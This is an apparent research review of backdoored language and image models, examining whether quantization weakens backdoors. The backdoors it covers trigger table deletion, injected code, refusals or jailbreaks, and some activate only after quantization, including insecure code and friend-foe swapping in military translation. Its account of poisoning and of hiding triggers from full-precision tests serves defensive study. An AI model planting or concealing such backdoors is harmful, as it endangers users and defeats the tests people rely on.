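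They then loaded each fine-tuned model at full precision, at 8 bits and at 4 bits, using the bitsandbytes library. At each precision, each model answered 1,024 questions with the trigger and 1,024 without it. The models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), which removes most of the randomness from the output. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained the word DROP.

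In the results table, "query similarity" compares the query a model writes for a clean question with the reference query. It is the number of grammatical pieces the two queries share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column is for separate models that Hussain and colleagues trained without poisoned data.

| Model | Precision | Outputs with DROP, of 1,024 | ASR | Query similarity, poisoned | Query similarity, clean-trained |
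|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | Full | 804 | 78.52% | 69.9% | 51.2% |
| CodeLlama | 8 bits | 783 | 76.46% | 69.2% | 55.0% |
| CodeLlama | 4 bits | 578 | 56.45% | 73.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama-2 | Full | 271 | 26.46% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Llama-2 | 8 bits | 285 | 27.83% | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama-2 | 4 bits | 243 | 23.73% | 85.2% | 86.5% |

The clean-trained models never produced DROP at any precision, even when the question contained the trigger. The deletions therefore came from the poisoned data, and ordinary answers did not match the keyword test by accident.

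Llama-2's low ASR is surprising because half of its training examples contained the attack, and Wang and colleagues implanted a much stronger backdoor in smaller models with only 20 poisoned samples. Llama-2 learned to write SQL well but learned the backdoor poorly, perhaps because training was so short. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how quantization affects a backdoor that works nearly every time.

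### CodeLlama's odd improvement

At 4 bits, the trojaned CodeLlama's ASR fell and its clean utility rose, both of which a defender wants. The rise in utility is unexpected, because rounding a finished model's weights normally lowers accuracy slightly. The clean-trained CodeLlama's utility rose even more, from 51.2% to 72.0%.

In one sample, the clean-trained model was asked for the crowd size at an Essendon football match on 4 July 1981. At 8 bits, it answered "4,712" and then made up further exercises instead of writing a query. At 4 bits, it wrote the expected query exactly. CodeLlama had apparently only partly learned that its task was to write SQL, and 4-bit rounding happened to push more of its answers toward the expected queries.

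Hussain and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama generalized poorly on this task, that 4-bit rounding made it less unstable, and that the same effect lowered the ASR. They did not measure instability separately. They also suggest that turning English into SQL may need more natural-language understanding than CodeLlama has. But Snowflake's *Fine-Tuning Improves the Performance of Meta’s Code Llama on SQL Code Generation* reports that, in the company's own tests, CodeLlama models beat Llama 2 models by 11 to 30 percentage points on text-to-SQL before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning narrowed the gap. So CodeLlama's poor results here probably have more to do with this training set-up than with the model.

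Quantized code models sometimes get better results than the originals. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared code models before and after quantization on prompts with small changes, such as synonyms or altered capitals. The quantized model held up better in 51.59% of the comparisons and the original in 42.86%. They also cite a 12.2% gain for a version of CodeLlama-7B fine-tuned on top of a 4-bit base. That model could adapt to the rounding during training, whereas Hussain and colleagues rounded theirs after training.

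For the poisoned CodeLlama, part of the gain may come from the backdoor itself. In one run, the model added DROP to about 33% of its answers to clean questions at full precision and about 20% at 4 bits. Each stray command increases the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn an answer into the reference. The command in the paper's typical example is 28 characters long, so removing it from 13% of answers should cut the average distance by about 3.6. The measured average fell by only 0.7, from 16.2 to 15.5. If these figures describe the same run, the improvement came from fewer stray DROP commands, and the rest of the query got slightly worse on average at 4 bits.

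This can't explain the clean-trained model's gain, because that model had no stray deletions to lose. Rounding CodeLlama to 4 bits changed its answers quite generally. In one triggered example about a footballer, the poisoned model's full-precision query searched for the nationality "scotland" and then deleted the table. Its 4-bit query searched for "sco", as the reference query does, and deleted nothing. The clean-trained model, which had no backdoor, also switched from "scotland" to "sco" at 4 bits on the same question without the trigger. The missing deletion could well be another side effect of the same general change.

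### Deletions without the trigger

A backdoor that fires on a third of ordinary questions is poorly hidden, since anyone trying out the model would probably notice it within a few minutes. These false activations also make the ASR hard to interpret, because some of the triggered outputs would have contained DROP without the trigger.

Subtracting the deletion rate on clean questions from the ASR gives a rough measure of what the trigger adds. The difference is about 45 points at full precision (78.5 minus 33) and about 36 points at 4 bits (56.4 minus 20). By this measure, rounding weakened the trigger's effect by about 9 points, much less than the 22-point drop in ASR. Deletions fell by 28% on triggered questions and by about 40% on clean ones, so CodeLlama seems to have become less likely to delete tables in general. The 9-point figure is an estimate because Hussain and colleagues give the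 clean-question rates only approximately and for a single run.

The high poisoning rate probably contributed. When half of all training answers contain DROP, a model can lower its training error by adding the command often, before it has learned when to add it. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would poison far fewer examples. It is an open question whether rounding would affect a more selective backdoor in the same way.

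Llama-2 was more selective but less consistent. In one run, fewer than 1% of clean questions produced DROP at any precision. In another, the rate was around 3% at full precision and 8 bits but around 11% at 4 bits, so 4-bit rounding made the model more dangerous to users who had never typed the trigger.

Counting one keyword also doesn't measure whether the attack would work. An output that contained DROP with a misspelled table name would count as a success, although the command would fail. The successful outputs printed in the paper name the right table, but rounding could damage the rest of a command while leaving the keyword intact. The 4-bit ASR would then overstate the remaining danger. Running the outputs against a disposable database would show which commands work.

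### Lurking trojans

ASR counts all failed attacks the same, even if the model came very close to producing the target behaviour. Hussain and colleagues call a backdoor "lurking" when the trigger makes the target likely but not quite likely enough to appear.

They measure this with what they call the payload signal. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries for these two models. The metric picks out the tokens that belong to the target and adds up their probabilities over all the steps of the output. The models split DROP into two tokens, "D" and "ROP", and the researchers tracked those. The signal for one input is therefore

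$$S=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a_j+b_j\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the probabilities of "D" and "ROP" at step $j$.

Suppose the model has finished a query and gives "D" a probability of 0.45 and a line break 0.50. Greedy decoding picks the line break, and the output is harmless. If no other step adds anything, the payload signal is 0.45. For another question, "D" might get only 0.01. Both attacks count as failures in ASR, but the model was much closer to writing the command that deletes a table in the first case. If "D" instead gets 0.90 and "ROP" then gets 0.99, the command appears and the signal is 1.89.

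The near miss matters because a slightly different question, or a little more training on poisoned data, could make the model output the command. Many applications also choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, in which case the model in the example would pick "D" 45% of the time. Rounding noise can also change a close decision in either direction, which may be why Llama-2 produced 14 more deletions at 8 bits than at full precision.

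In Llama-2, the signal fell steadily as precision dropped. In CodeLlama, the average was about the same at full precision and 8 bits. At 4 bits the average fell sharply, but the median rose. More than half of CodeLlama's triggered outputs still contained DROP at 4 bits, so the median describes a question on which the attack worked. These results suggest that rounding stopped the deletion for some questions and left the model at least as confident in it on many others, since both the average and the median would have fallen if the signal had weakened evenly.

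The metric probably misses some trojans that are still present but don't show in the output. In the poisoned answers, a semicolon comes before DROP, so the attack effectively depends on whether the model writes that semicolon or ends the query. A model that gave the semicolon 49% and a line break 51% would come close to deleting the table, but it would write the line break, "D" might never become likely, and the payload signal could stay near zero. The semicolon's probability at that point would measure more directly how close the attack came.

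### Sampling error and training runs

Each ASR comes from a finite set of questions, so part of any difference could be luck in which questions the researchers happened to draw. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

CodeLlama's drop of 22.1 percentage points from full precision to 4 bits has a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 26 points. Llama-2's drop of 2.7 points has a standard error of 1.9 points, and its interval of about −1 to 6.5 points includes zero.

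The formula treats the two sets of questions as independent, but the models answered the same questions at every precision. For CodeLlama, this probably makes the estimate less uncertain than the formula suggests. For Llama-2, the uncertainty depends on how many individual answers changed, which the paper does not report. The drop would be clear if 28 outputs lost the command and none gained it, but could plausibly be due to chance if 128 lost it and 100 gained it.

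So this particular CodeLlama almost certainly deleted fewer tables at 4 bits. Testing more questions on the same weights cannot show whether another CodeLlama trained by the same recipe would do the same. A new training run starts from different random adapter values and sees the examples in a different order, so it may learn a stronger or weaker backdoor, with different margins.

Hussain and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different split of the data. They report that CodeLlama's ASR again dropped at 4 bits and that Llama-2's again stayed about the same, although the precision with the highest or lowest ASR could differ between the two splits. They give no ASR figures for the repeat. Two drops in two attempts are encouraging but weak evidence, because if rounding were equally likely to raise or lower ASR in a newly trained model, both attempts would show a drop a quarter of the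 time.

Results also seem to vary a good deal with training. At full precision, the CodeLlama trained on poisoned data wrote much better queries than the one trained on clean data (69.9% against 51.2%), and there is no obvious reason why poisoning would help. Llama-2's rate of stray deletions at 4 bits was below 1% in one run and about 11% in another.

In a further experiment, reported in an appendix, Hussain and colleagues quantized the base model before fine-tuning, then ran every finished model at full precision.

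| Model | Base precision during training | ASR | Query similarity, poisoned | Edit distance, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | Full | 78.52% | 69.9% | 16.2 |
| CodeLlama | 8 bits | 31.35% | 77.6% | 12.2 |
| CodeLlama | 4 bits | 31.93% | 76.1% | 12.2 |
| Llama-2 | Full | 26.46% | 87.3% | 6.1 |
| Llama-2 | 8 bits | 36.52% | 81.6% | 13.4 |
| Llama-2 | 4 bits | 11.72% | 57.7% | 96.9 |

Training on an 8-bit base cut CodeLlama's ASR by 47 points, and the clean queries improved. Yet loading a finished CodeLlama at 8 bits lowered its ASR by only 2 points, so 8-bit rounding hardly changes what the model does. Such a small change seems unlikely to cause a 47-point difference through training unless training is very sensitive to small disturbances, in which case two runs at the same precision could also differ widely. Alternatively, the training software may treat quantized models differently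 in some other way. Hugging Face's *Quantization*, a guide to the usual tools, includes an extra preparation step for quantized models before adapter training.

Llama-2 did not follow this pattern. Its ASR rose when the base was at 8 bits and fell to its lowest at 4 bits, but the 4-bit model was also severely damaged. Its answers were on average almost 97 characters away from the reference, compared with 6 for the model trained at full precision, so the drop in ASR is not evidence that quantization selectively removed the backdoor.

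Several training runs at each precision would show how much of this comes from quantization. The right comparison is between each trained model's change from full precision to 4 bits and how much that change varies between models.

### Which weights did the software round?

As explained at the start, rounding reaches a LoRA adapter's weights only if someone merges the adapter into the base first. With $Q$ for rounding, $W$ for the base weights and $sL_1L_2$ for the adapter's contribution, the two arrangements compute

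$$Y_{\text{separate}}=X\,Q(W)+s\,XL_1L_2,\qquad Y_{\text{merged}}=X\,Q(W+sL_1L_2).$$

In the separate case, all 16.8 million parameters trained on the poisoned data stay at higher precision. Quantization doesn't affect them, much as JPEG's lossy step doesn't affect a Jsteg message, which is added afterward. The experiment therefore tests whether quantization erases the backdoor only in the merged case.

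The paper leaves unclear whether the LoRA adapter had been merged into the model's weights by the second loading point. It describes the weights at that point as containing what the model learned in both pre-training and fine-tuning, which fits merged weights. But it also says the researchers loaded each model with "the same LoRA settings" as in training. A merged model has no separate adapter, so loading it requires no LoRA settings.

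The appendix suggests that the adapters at least existed as separate files. Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes* states that training at 8 or 4 bits works only for extra parameters added to the model, so the models fine-tuned on quantized bases must have learned the backdoor in their adapters. To run these models at full precision afterwards, the researchers would normally have loaded a fresh copy of the base model and added the adapter to it, though they could still have merged the two at that point.

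Other evidence is indirect. Hussain and colleagues took their LoRA settings from a public recipe for fine-tuning CodeLlama. A GitHub user, cmosguy, posted a copy of that recipe in *debugging a codellama finetuning*, with the same dataset, adapter rank, learning rate and batch size. The copy loads the base model at 8 bits and attaches the adapter separately, and the line that would merge them is disabled. Hugging Face's documentation also describes loading the base model first, at reduced precision if desired, and then adding the adapter. Researchers who followed the usual route would have ended up with separate adapters.

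The paper doesn't mention a merging step or link to code that would show whether there was one. Hussain's *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) describes a public collection of 72 models from the same research group, 45 of them poisoned, but they are versions of CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5 and don't include the two Llama models. The adapters were more likely kept separate than merged, but the published information doesn't rule out either.

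If the adapters did stay separate, CodeLlama's drop would have come from rounding the base model, not from erosion of the learned change. An adapter trained on the original base raises the likelihood of the deletion command by a certain amount. If the rounded base is more likely to end the query, that increase may no longer be enough to produce the command. Rounding errors in early layers also change the inputs to adapters in later layers. This explanation would fit the clean-trained CodeLlama, which had no backdoor but whose behaviour still shifted substantially at 4 bits.

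If the researchers merged the adapters first, the result is better evidence about erosion, and it suggests that much of the learned change survived, since the command still appeared in 56% of triggered outputs. That would match the last section's expectation for ordinary fine-tuning, because the learning rate was 0.0003, at least thirty times the usual rate for unlearning. However, the learning rate for an adapter's small matrices does not directly give the size of the changes in the full weights. Hussain and colleagues did not report those sizes, so readers cannot compare them with the quantization step.

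The 4-bit format matters more in the merged case. The paper mentions only the library's basic 4-bit setting, which Hugging Face says defaults to FP4. Yuan and Yuan found that FP4's wide central cell made it especially likely to reverse small changes. If the researchers left the default in place, the same merged model might keep more of its backdoor in NF4 or a GGUF file. At 8 bits, the library avoids some of the worst rounding errors by computing at 16 bits wherever the values passing through a layer are unusually large, which helps explain why so little changed.

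A fairly small experiment would separate the two explanations. A researcher would attach one poisoned adapter to a 4-bit base and measure the ASR and the rate of deletions on clean questions. They would then merge the same adapter into the full-precision base, quantize the result in the same format, and measure both again. If the two versions lose about the same amount, rounding the base is enough to explain the drop. If the merged version loses much more, the difference shows the effect of rounding the learned change itself.

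## Comparative tests that use quantization as a defence

Hussain and colleagues built their experiment around quantization. Other researchers have tested it as one of several standard defences, usually to show that a new method does better. They cover more models and more kinds of backdoor, and nearly all of their tests use 4-bit weights, but they say little about how they rounded the weights.

### The case for quantization

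In *CLEANGEN*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest that quantization's coarser computation may counteract unintended behaviour introduced by poisoning. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest that it may stop backdoor-related neurons from activating. Quantization also takes a defender very little effort, since it needs no knowledge of the trigger and no retraining.

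This argument does not explain why rounding should harm a backdoor more than the ordinary abilities stored in the same weights. Rounding reversed small weight changes in the unlearning experiments, but most backdoor training uses much higher learning rates.

The idea of using quantization as a defence also seems to have come from a different problem. *CLEANGEN*, *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) all cite a 2019 paper by Khalid and colleagues for it. Judging by its title, that paper is about adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to the input of an honestly trained model. Rounding can plausibly wipe out such changes, much as JPEG wipes out a faint message. But a backdoor's trigger can be a whole word or phrase, and the association that makes it work is in the weights.

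In *CLEANGEN*'s results, the attack success rate rose after quantization for three of the five attacks, although Min and colleagues also write that the paper demonstrated the benefit of quantization against poisoned data.

### Code injection

Min and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama to add `print("pwned")`, a harmless stand-in for malicious code, to their Python code whenever a request contained the word "BadMagic". They poisoned 500 examples, less than 1% of the training set, whereas Hussain and colleagues had poisoned half of theirs. At 4 bits, the attack success rate fell from 63.4% to 33.3% for the smaller model and went from 73.0% to 73.5% for the larger one.

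The test problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. A rate of 63.4% matches 104 out of 164, but no whole number out of 164 gives 33.3% or 73.5%. The scoring therefore probably left out some answers, and the rates before and after quantization may describe different sets of tasks. Chance is still unlikely to explain a 30-point drop, because the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points even if only 60 of the quantized model's answers had counted.

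Pruning, which deleted the smallest weights in each model, had almost the same effect as rounding. The ASR was 33.0% for the smaller CodeLlama and 72.4% for the larger one. Since two different kinds of damage gave nearly the same results, the smaller model's backdoor may have been easy to disturb. The experiment used only one poisoned model of each size, so it cannot show whether size made the difference.

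In *CLEANGEN*, 4-bit quantization raised the attack success rate (ASR) of a code-injection attack on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, from 45% to 52%. The increase may be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that quantization erased the backdoor.

Both papers measured clean utility with MT-Bench, a set of general questions that another language model grades out of 10. The smaller CodeLlama scored 3.00 before quantization and 2.98 after, so its score barely changed while the ASR halved. But neither comparison includes a test of coding ability. If the 4-bit model wrote less working Python, it might also insert the attacker's line less often.

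### Insults, refusals and jailbreaks

Most of the other tests involve chat models. Some backdoors make the model insult the user, and others make it refuse harmless requests. Jailbreak backdoors make it answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The triggers include a made-up word, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" and the words "Current year: 2024".

The table combines the 4-bit results for backdoors learned from poisoned data. A number in brackets is the number of attacks averaged in that row. Clean utility is the MT-Bench score before and after quantization unless the cell lists another measure. The papers used different graders, so scores are comparable only within a paper. "DeCNIP" is the pruning method that Li, Han and colleagues proposed.

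| Study | Model | Target behaviour | ASR before | ASR at 4 bits | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B | Code injection | 63.4% | 33.3% | 3.00 → 2.98 |
| Min and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | Code injection | 73.0% | 73.5% | 3.18 → 3.26 |
| *CLEANGEN* | Alpaca-7B | Code injection | 45% | 52% | 5.02 → 4.49 |
| *CLEANGEN* | Alpaca and Vicuna, 7B | Biased or harmful replies (4) | 49% | 50% | 5.83 → 5.59 |
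| Min and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Insults (5) | 33.2% | 15.8% | 2.51 → 2.37 |
| Min and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | Insults (5) | 57.2% | 51.8% | 2.65 → 2.77 |
| Min and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Insults (5) | 53.3% | 56.0% | 3.41 → 3.35 |
| Min and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Refusal (5) | 84.1% | 39.5% | 4.39 → 4.35 |
| *BackdoorLLM* | Llama-2-7B | Refusal (5) | 84.1% | 81.5% | Perplexity 7.66 → 7.56 |
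| Min and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | Refusal (5) | 90.1% | 65.5% | 4.99 → 4.70 |
| Min and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Refusal (5) | 85.3% | 83.3% | 5.18 → 5.10 |
| *BackdoorLLM* | Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak (5) | 84.2% | 83.0% | Perplexity 7.42 → 7.42 |
| DeCNIP paper | Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak (2) | 87.4% | 82.6% | HumanEval 12.1% → 11.0% |
| DeCNIP paper | Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak (2) | 86.1% | 49.2% | HumanEval 49.1% → 46.3% |
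| DeCNIP paper | Gemma-2-9B | Jailbreak (2) | 31.7% | 12.2% | HumanEval 60.4% → 57.9% |
| DeCNIP paper | Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak (2) | 85.4% | 70.3% | HumanEval 77.2% → 72.4% |
| DeCNIP paper | Qwen3-8B | Jailbreak (2) | 80.3% | 82.9% | HumanEval 80.1% → 79.1% |

Two of the starting rates used here differ from those printed in the papers. Min and colleagues give an average of 92.1% for refusal attacks on Llama-2-7B, but the five results behind it average 84.1%. *BackdoorLLM* starts the jailbreak attacks in its defence comparison at an average of 96.1%, which matches its results for a different task, sentiment misclassification. Its jailbreak results average 84.2%, so the apparent 13-point benefit of quantization against those attacks shrinks to about one point.

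The DeCNIP paper reports a larger set of results that includes backdoors made by editing weights directly. Across its four attacks and five models, the mean ASR fell from 65.2% to 52.3%, although Qwen3-8B's rose from 64.6% to 67.0%. For the two attacks that used poisoned data, the mean fell from 74.2% to 59.4%.

The table's results for Llama-3.1-8B are among the most encouraging for quantization. The ASR fell by 37 points, while the model's HumanEval score fell by only about 3. But the target behaviour was answering harmful requests, not writing malicious code. None of these papers measured both a code backdoor and coding ability in the same quantized model.

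The rows that average several attacks hide some variation. The full table covers 57 before-and-after comparisons, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, June 2026), described below, adds three more. The ASR fell in 43 of these 60 comparisons and rose in 17. Of the 48 comparisons in which the attack worked at least half the time at full precision, 4-bit quantization brought the ASR below 10% in only one. The comparisons are not all independent, since two papers started from the same refusal attacks, but they are strong evidence that ordinary 4-bit quantization does not reliably remove backdoors.

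In the one exception, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" made Llama-2-13B refuse harmless requests. Quantization reduced the ASR from 90.9% to zero, and the MT-Bench score only from 5.00 to 4.71. Fine-tuning and pruning also reduced the ASR to about 1%, so the backdoor was probably fragile in general. With the same trigger and target behaviour, the ASR after quantization was 56.9% in Llama-2-7B and 57.6% in Mistral-7B.

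### The same attacks, with different results

Min and colleagues and *BackdoorLLM* report identical attack success rates (ASR) before quantization for the five refusal attacks on Llama-2-7B, and the papers share two authors. Both describe the defence as INT4 quantization, yet the average ASR after quantization was 39.5% in one paper and 81.5% in the other. That 42-point gap is larger than the effect of quantization in nearly every row of the table.

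Neither paper names the quantization software or reports how many weights shared a scale. The unlearning experiments showed that such settings can determine whether a small weight change survives. Both papers used LoRA adapters to train the backdoors, but neither reports whether the researchers merged the adapters into the model before rounding, so one of the tests may not have rounded the weights that held the backdoor. A difference in quantization settings or adapter merging could explain the gap, as could an unreported difference in how the researchers generated or scored the answers.

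Results for Llama-3.1-8B also disagree. In the DeCNIP paper, the ASR of two jailbreak backdoors fell from 86.1% to 49.2%. Iwahana and colleagues tested three other jailbreak backdoors in the same model, with smaller effects:

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR at 4 bits | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 83.8% | 82.8% | 5.30 | 5.12 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 5.21 | 4.91 |
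| A particular sentence structure | 77.8% | 68.7% | 5.04 | 4.84 |

Each rate comes from a single run of 99 prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by about one percentage point. The largest drop was nine prompts. Its standard error is about 6 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so the drop could be due to chance.

Scoring may account for some of the disagreement. Iwahana and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a keyword search found no refusal. The DeCNIP paper required one classifier to judge the answer unsafe and another to confirm that it followed the harmful instruction. If a 4-bit model tried to comply but gave a vague or garbled answer, the attack would count as a success under the first method but probably not under the second. The ASR measured by the second method could then fall because the answers had become worse, even if the trigger still overrode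 the model's refusals.

Four of the five language-model papers propose their own defence and use quantization as a baseline, so their authors had little reason to test several quantizers or repeat the baseline on newly trained models. The resulting figures are useful for judging whether quantization is a dependable defence, but they are poor estimates of how much a particular 4-bit format weakens a backdoor.

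### Fine-tuning and pruning

The same papers tested two other general-purpose defences, pruning and fine-tuning on clean or safe examples. The next table compares both with quantization on the same attacks.

| Attacks | No defence | 4 bits | Fine-tuning | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection, CodeLlama-7B | 63.4% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 33.0% |
| Code injection, CodeLlama-13B | 73.0% | 73.5% | 9.9% | 72.4% |
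| Code injection, Alpaca-7B | 45% | 52% | 38% | 0% |
| Min and colleagues, insults and refusals (30) | 67.2% | 52.0% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| *BackdoorLLM*, refusals (5) | 84.1% | 81.5% | 38.0% | 27.2% |
| *BackdoorLLM*, jailbreaks (5) | 84.2% | 83.0% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| DeCNIP paper, jailbreaks from poisoned data (10) | 74.2% | 59.4% | 25.9% | 36.5% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, jailbreaks (3) | 84.9% | 79.8% | 56.6% | 79.1% |

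For the two CodeLlama models, fine-tuning on 100 clean examples worked far better as a defence than quantization, and it also raised their MT-Bench scores to 4.76 and 4.83. It was less dependable on other models. In Llama-2-7B, for example, it raised the success rate of one refusal attack from 94.5% to 98.5%.

*BackdoorLLM* found jailbreak backdoors hard to remove with almost any method, and suggests this is partly because a jailbreak has no fixed output for a defence to suppress. Min and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes a model to keep its internal activations consistent from layer to layer, reduced the success rate of refusal attacks to 4.7% but left that of jailbreak attacks at 85.6%. If a jailbreak backdoor survives at 4 bits, that is therefore weak evidence of how well a backdoor with one exact target, such as a fixed line of code, would survive.

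Fine-tuning and pruning can also damage a model's abilities much more than quantization does. Pruning eliminated the code-injection attack on Alpaca-7B but lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 5.02 to 2.90. In the DeCNIP paper, the ten models with backdoors from poisoned data solved an average of 55.8% of HumanEval problems without a defence and 53.4% at 4 bits, but only 35.0% after fine-tuning and 28.8% after pruning. In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning reduced both the average ASR and the average coding score to 0.6%.

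Quantization was often the weakest of the three defences, but in the one comparison that measured coding ability, it preserved that ability best. This fits the theory that whatever protects a model's ordinary abilities from rounding tends to protect the backdoor too.

The comparison is loose because the same names refer to different methods in the papers. For fine-tuning, Min and colleagues used general instructions, while Iwahana and colleagues used harmful requests paired with refusals, which directly trains against a jailbreak. For pruning, Min and colleagues deleted 35% of the weights in the Llama models, while Iwahana and colleagues zeroed the smaller half of the weights in the LoRA adapter, which amounted to only 0.15% of the whole model.

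In Iwahana and colleagues' pruning test, removing half of the adapter's weights reduced the average ASR by only about 6 points. If those weights roughly follow a bell curve, zeroing the smaller half causes a typical error of about 27% of the typical weight, compared with about 11% for rounding the adapter to 4 bits in blocks of 64. So these backdoors might well have survived direct rounding of their adapters. The estimate does not apply to a merged adapter, because the quantization step size then depends on the much larger base weights.

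### Image classifiers and backdoor detectors

Backdoored image classifiers show a similar pattern, and quantization can also make their backdoors harder to find. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs) so that a trigger, a small patch in the image, made them choose the attacker's label. They compared 32-bit models with 8-bit versions and versions with simulated 4-bit weights.

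The attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time at 8 bits and more than 90% of the time at 4 bits. These were strong backdoors to begin with, since the test protocol required an ASR of at least 95% at full precision. The 8-bit result may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which Pandey and Ye used, normally rounds linear layers but not convolutional ones. If most of the classifiers' weights were in convolutional layers, most of the model would have stayed at full precision. The 4-bit simulation is the better test because it rounded both kinds of layer.

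Pandey and Ye then ran five backdoor detectors on the models. The detection rate was 20% at full precision, or two detections in ten tests, and fell to zero at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the detector Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model.

Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small patch that would make a classifier give every image the same label. It finds the patch by following gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Integer arithmetic does not readily provide gradients, which may partly explain why the detector failed at 8 bits. The 4-bit simulation kept floating-point arithmetic, which would explain why the detector could still work at 4 bits.

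The experiment had too few detections at full precision to show how much quantization weakens detectors in general. It still gives a reason to scan a model before quantizing it, though someone who downloads only a 4-bit file may not have access to the full-precision weights.

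## Behaviour that appears only after quantization

The tests so far measured whether rounding weakens a backdoor that already works at full precision. Rounding can also produce harmful behaviour in a model that showed none before. This happened by accident in the unlearning experiments, where quantizing the models to 4 bits brought back text that unlearning seemed to have removed. An attacker can also cause it deliberately by planting what researchers call a quantization-conditioned backdoor.

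Such backdoors are possible because many full-precision models share one quantized version. Two models can differ in every weight and still produce the same quantized file, as long as each pair of corresponding weights rounds to the same value. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two such models can behave differently at full precision. One might write safe code and the other unsafe code, even though they are identical after rounding. Testing the full-precision model therefore does not establish how its quantized version behaves.

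### From image classifiers to insecure code

The early demonstrations used image classifiers. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) tested nine combinations of model and dataset. At full precision, a small patch in the corner of the image had almost no effect, with an ASR of at most about 1%. After a standard 8-bit conversion, the same patch made the classifiers choose the attacker's label at least 98.8% of the time. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than half a percentage point.

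Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, compared ordinary and conditioned backdoors. These are their results for one network, ResNet18, on small photographs.

| Precision | Ordinary backdoor, ASR | Accuracy | Conditioned backdoor, ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 98.3% | 91.7% | 11.3% | 93.3% |
| 8 bits | 97.5% | 91.5% | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| 4 bits | 34.9% | 75.4% | 100% | 88.6% |

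Rounding to 4 bits weakened the ordinary backdoor, at a heavy cost in accuracy, but activated the conditioned one.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the study of this problem to models that write code. The attacked models need no trigger in the prompt, because quantization itself triggers the behaviour. The table gives the share of code completions in which an automatic scanner found no vulnerability.

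| Model | Before the attack | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, INT8 | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 26.6% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |

At full precision, three of the four attacked models wrote safer code than the originals, so a security test run before quantization would have rated them as safer. The 8-bit version was the least secure in three of the four cases, so using more bits did not help.

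An ordinary coding benchmark would probably have missed the change. The attacked StarCoder-3b solved 23.6% of HumanEval problems at full precision and about 20% when quantized, roughly the same as the original model. However, the security tests covered only the four kinds of Python vulnerability that the attack targeted, so the 2.8% figure does not mean that 97% of all the code the model writes is unsafe.

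### Changing the quantizer

An attacker who publishes a full-precision model may not know which quantizer its users will choose. Dardini and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker guesses wrong by preparing four models for INT8 and then quantizing them in other formats. Two of the models, NLLB and M2M100, translated military messages from English into Ukrainian and were meant to swap friend and foe. The other two were meant to shift towards right-wing political framing. For those two, the table gives a likelihood ratio, where 1 is neutral and higher values favour the attacker's direction. Some entries are calculated from the transfer ratios in the paper.

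| Model | INT8, as prepared | NF4 | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, friend and foe swapped | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| M2M100, friend and foe swapped | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, likelihood ratio | 1.29 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-1B, likelihood ratio | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Changing the format removed most of the behaviour in three models, but NLLB still swapped nearly half the terms in NF4. The number of bits does not explain the change, because FP4 and NF4 are both 4-bit formats. The INT4 and FP4 results match for every model, so both labels may refer to the same format.

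We cannot tell how much the attack reduces performance on clean inputs, because the tests include no unattacked model quantized in the same way. When the quantizer matched the attack, quantization lowered the translation models' BLEU scores (a measure of overlap with reference translations) by 2 to 6 points and the other two models' accuracy on political and legal questions by 1 to 6 points. Dardini and colleagues describe these losses as occurring at full precision, but their tables show them after quantization.

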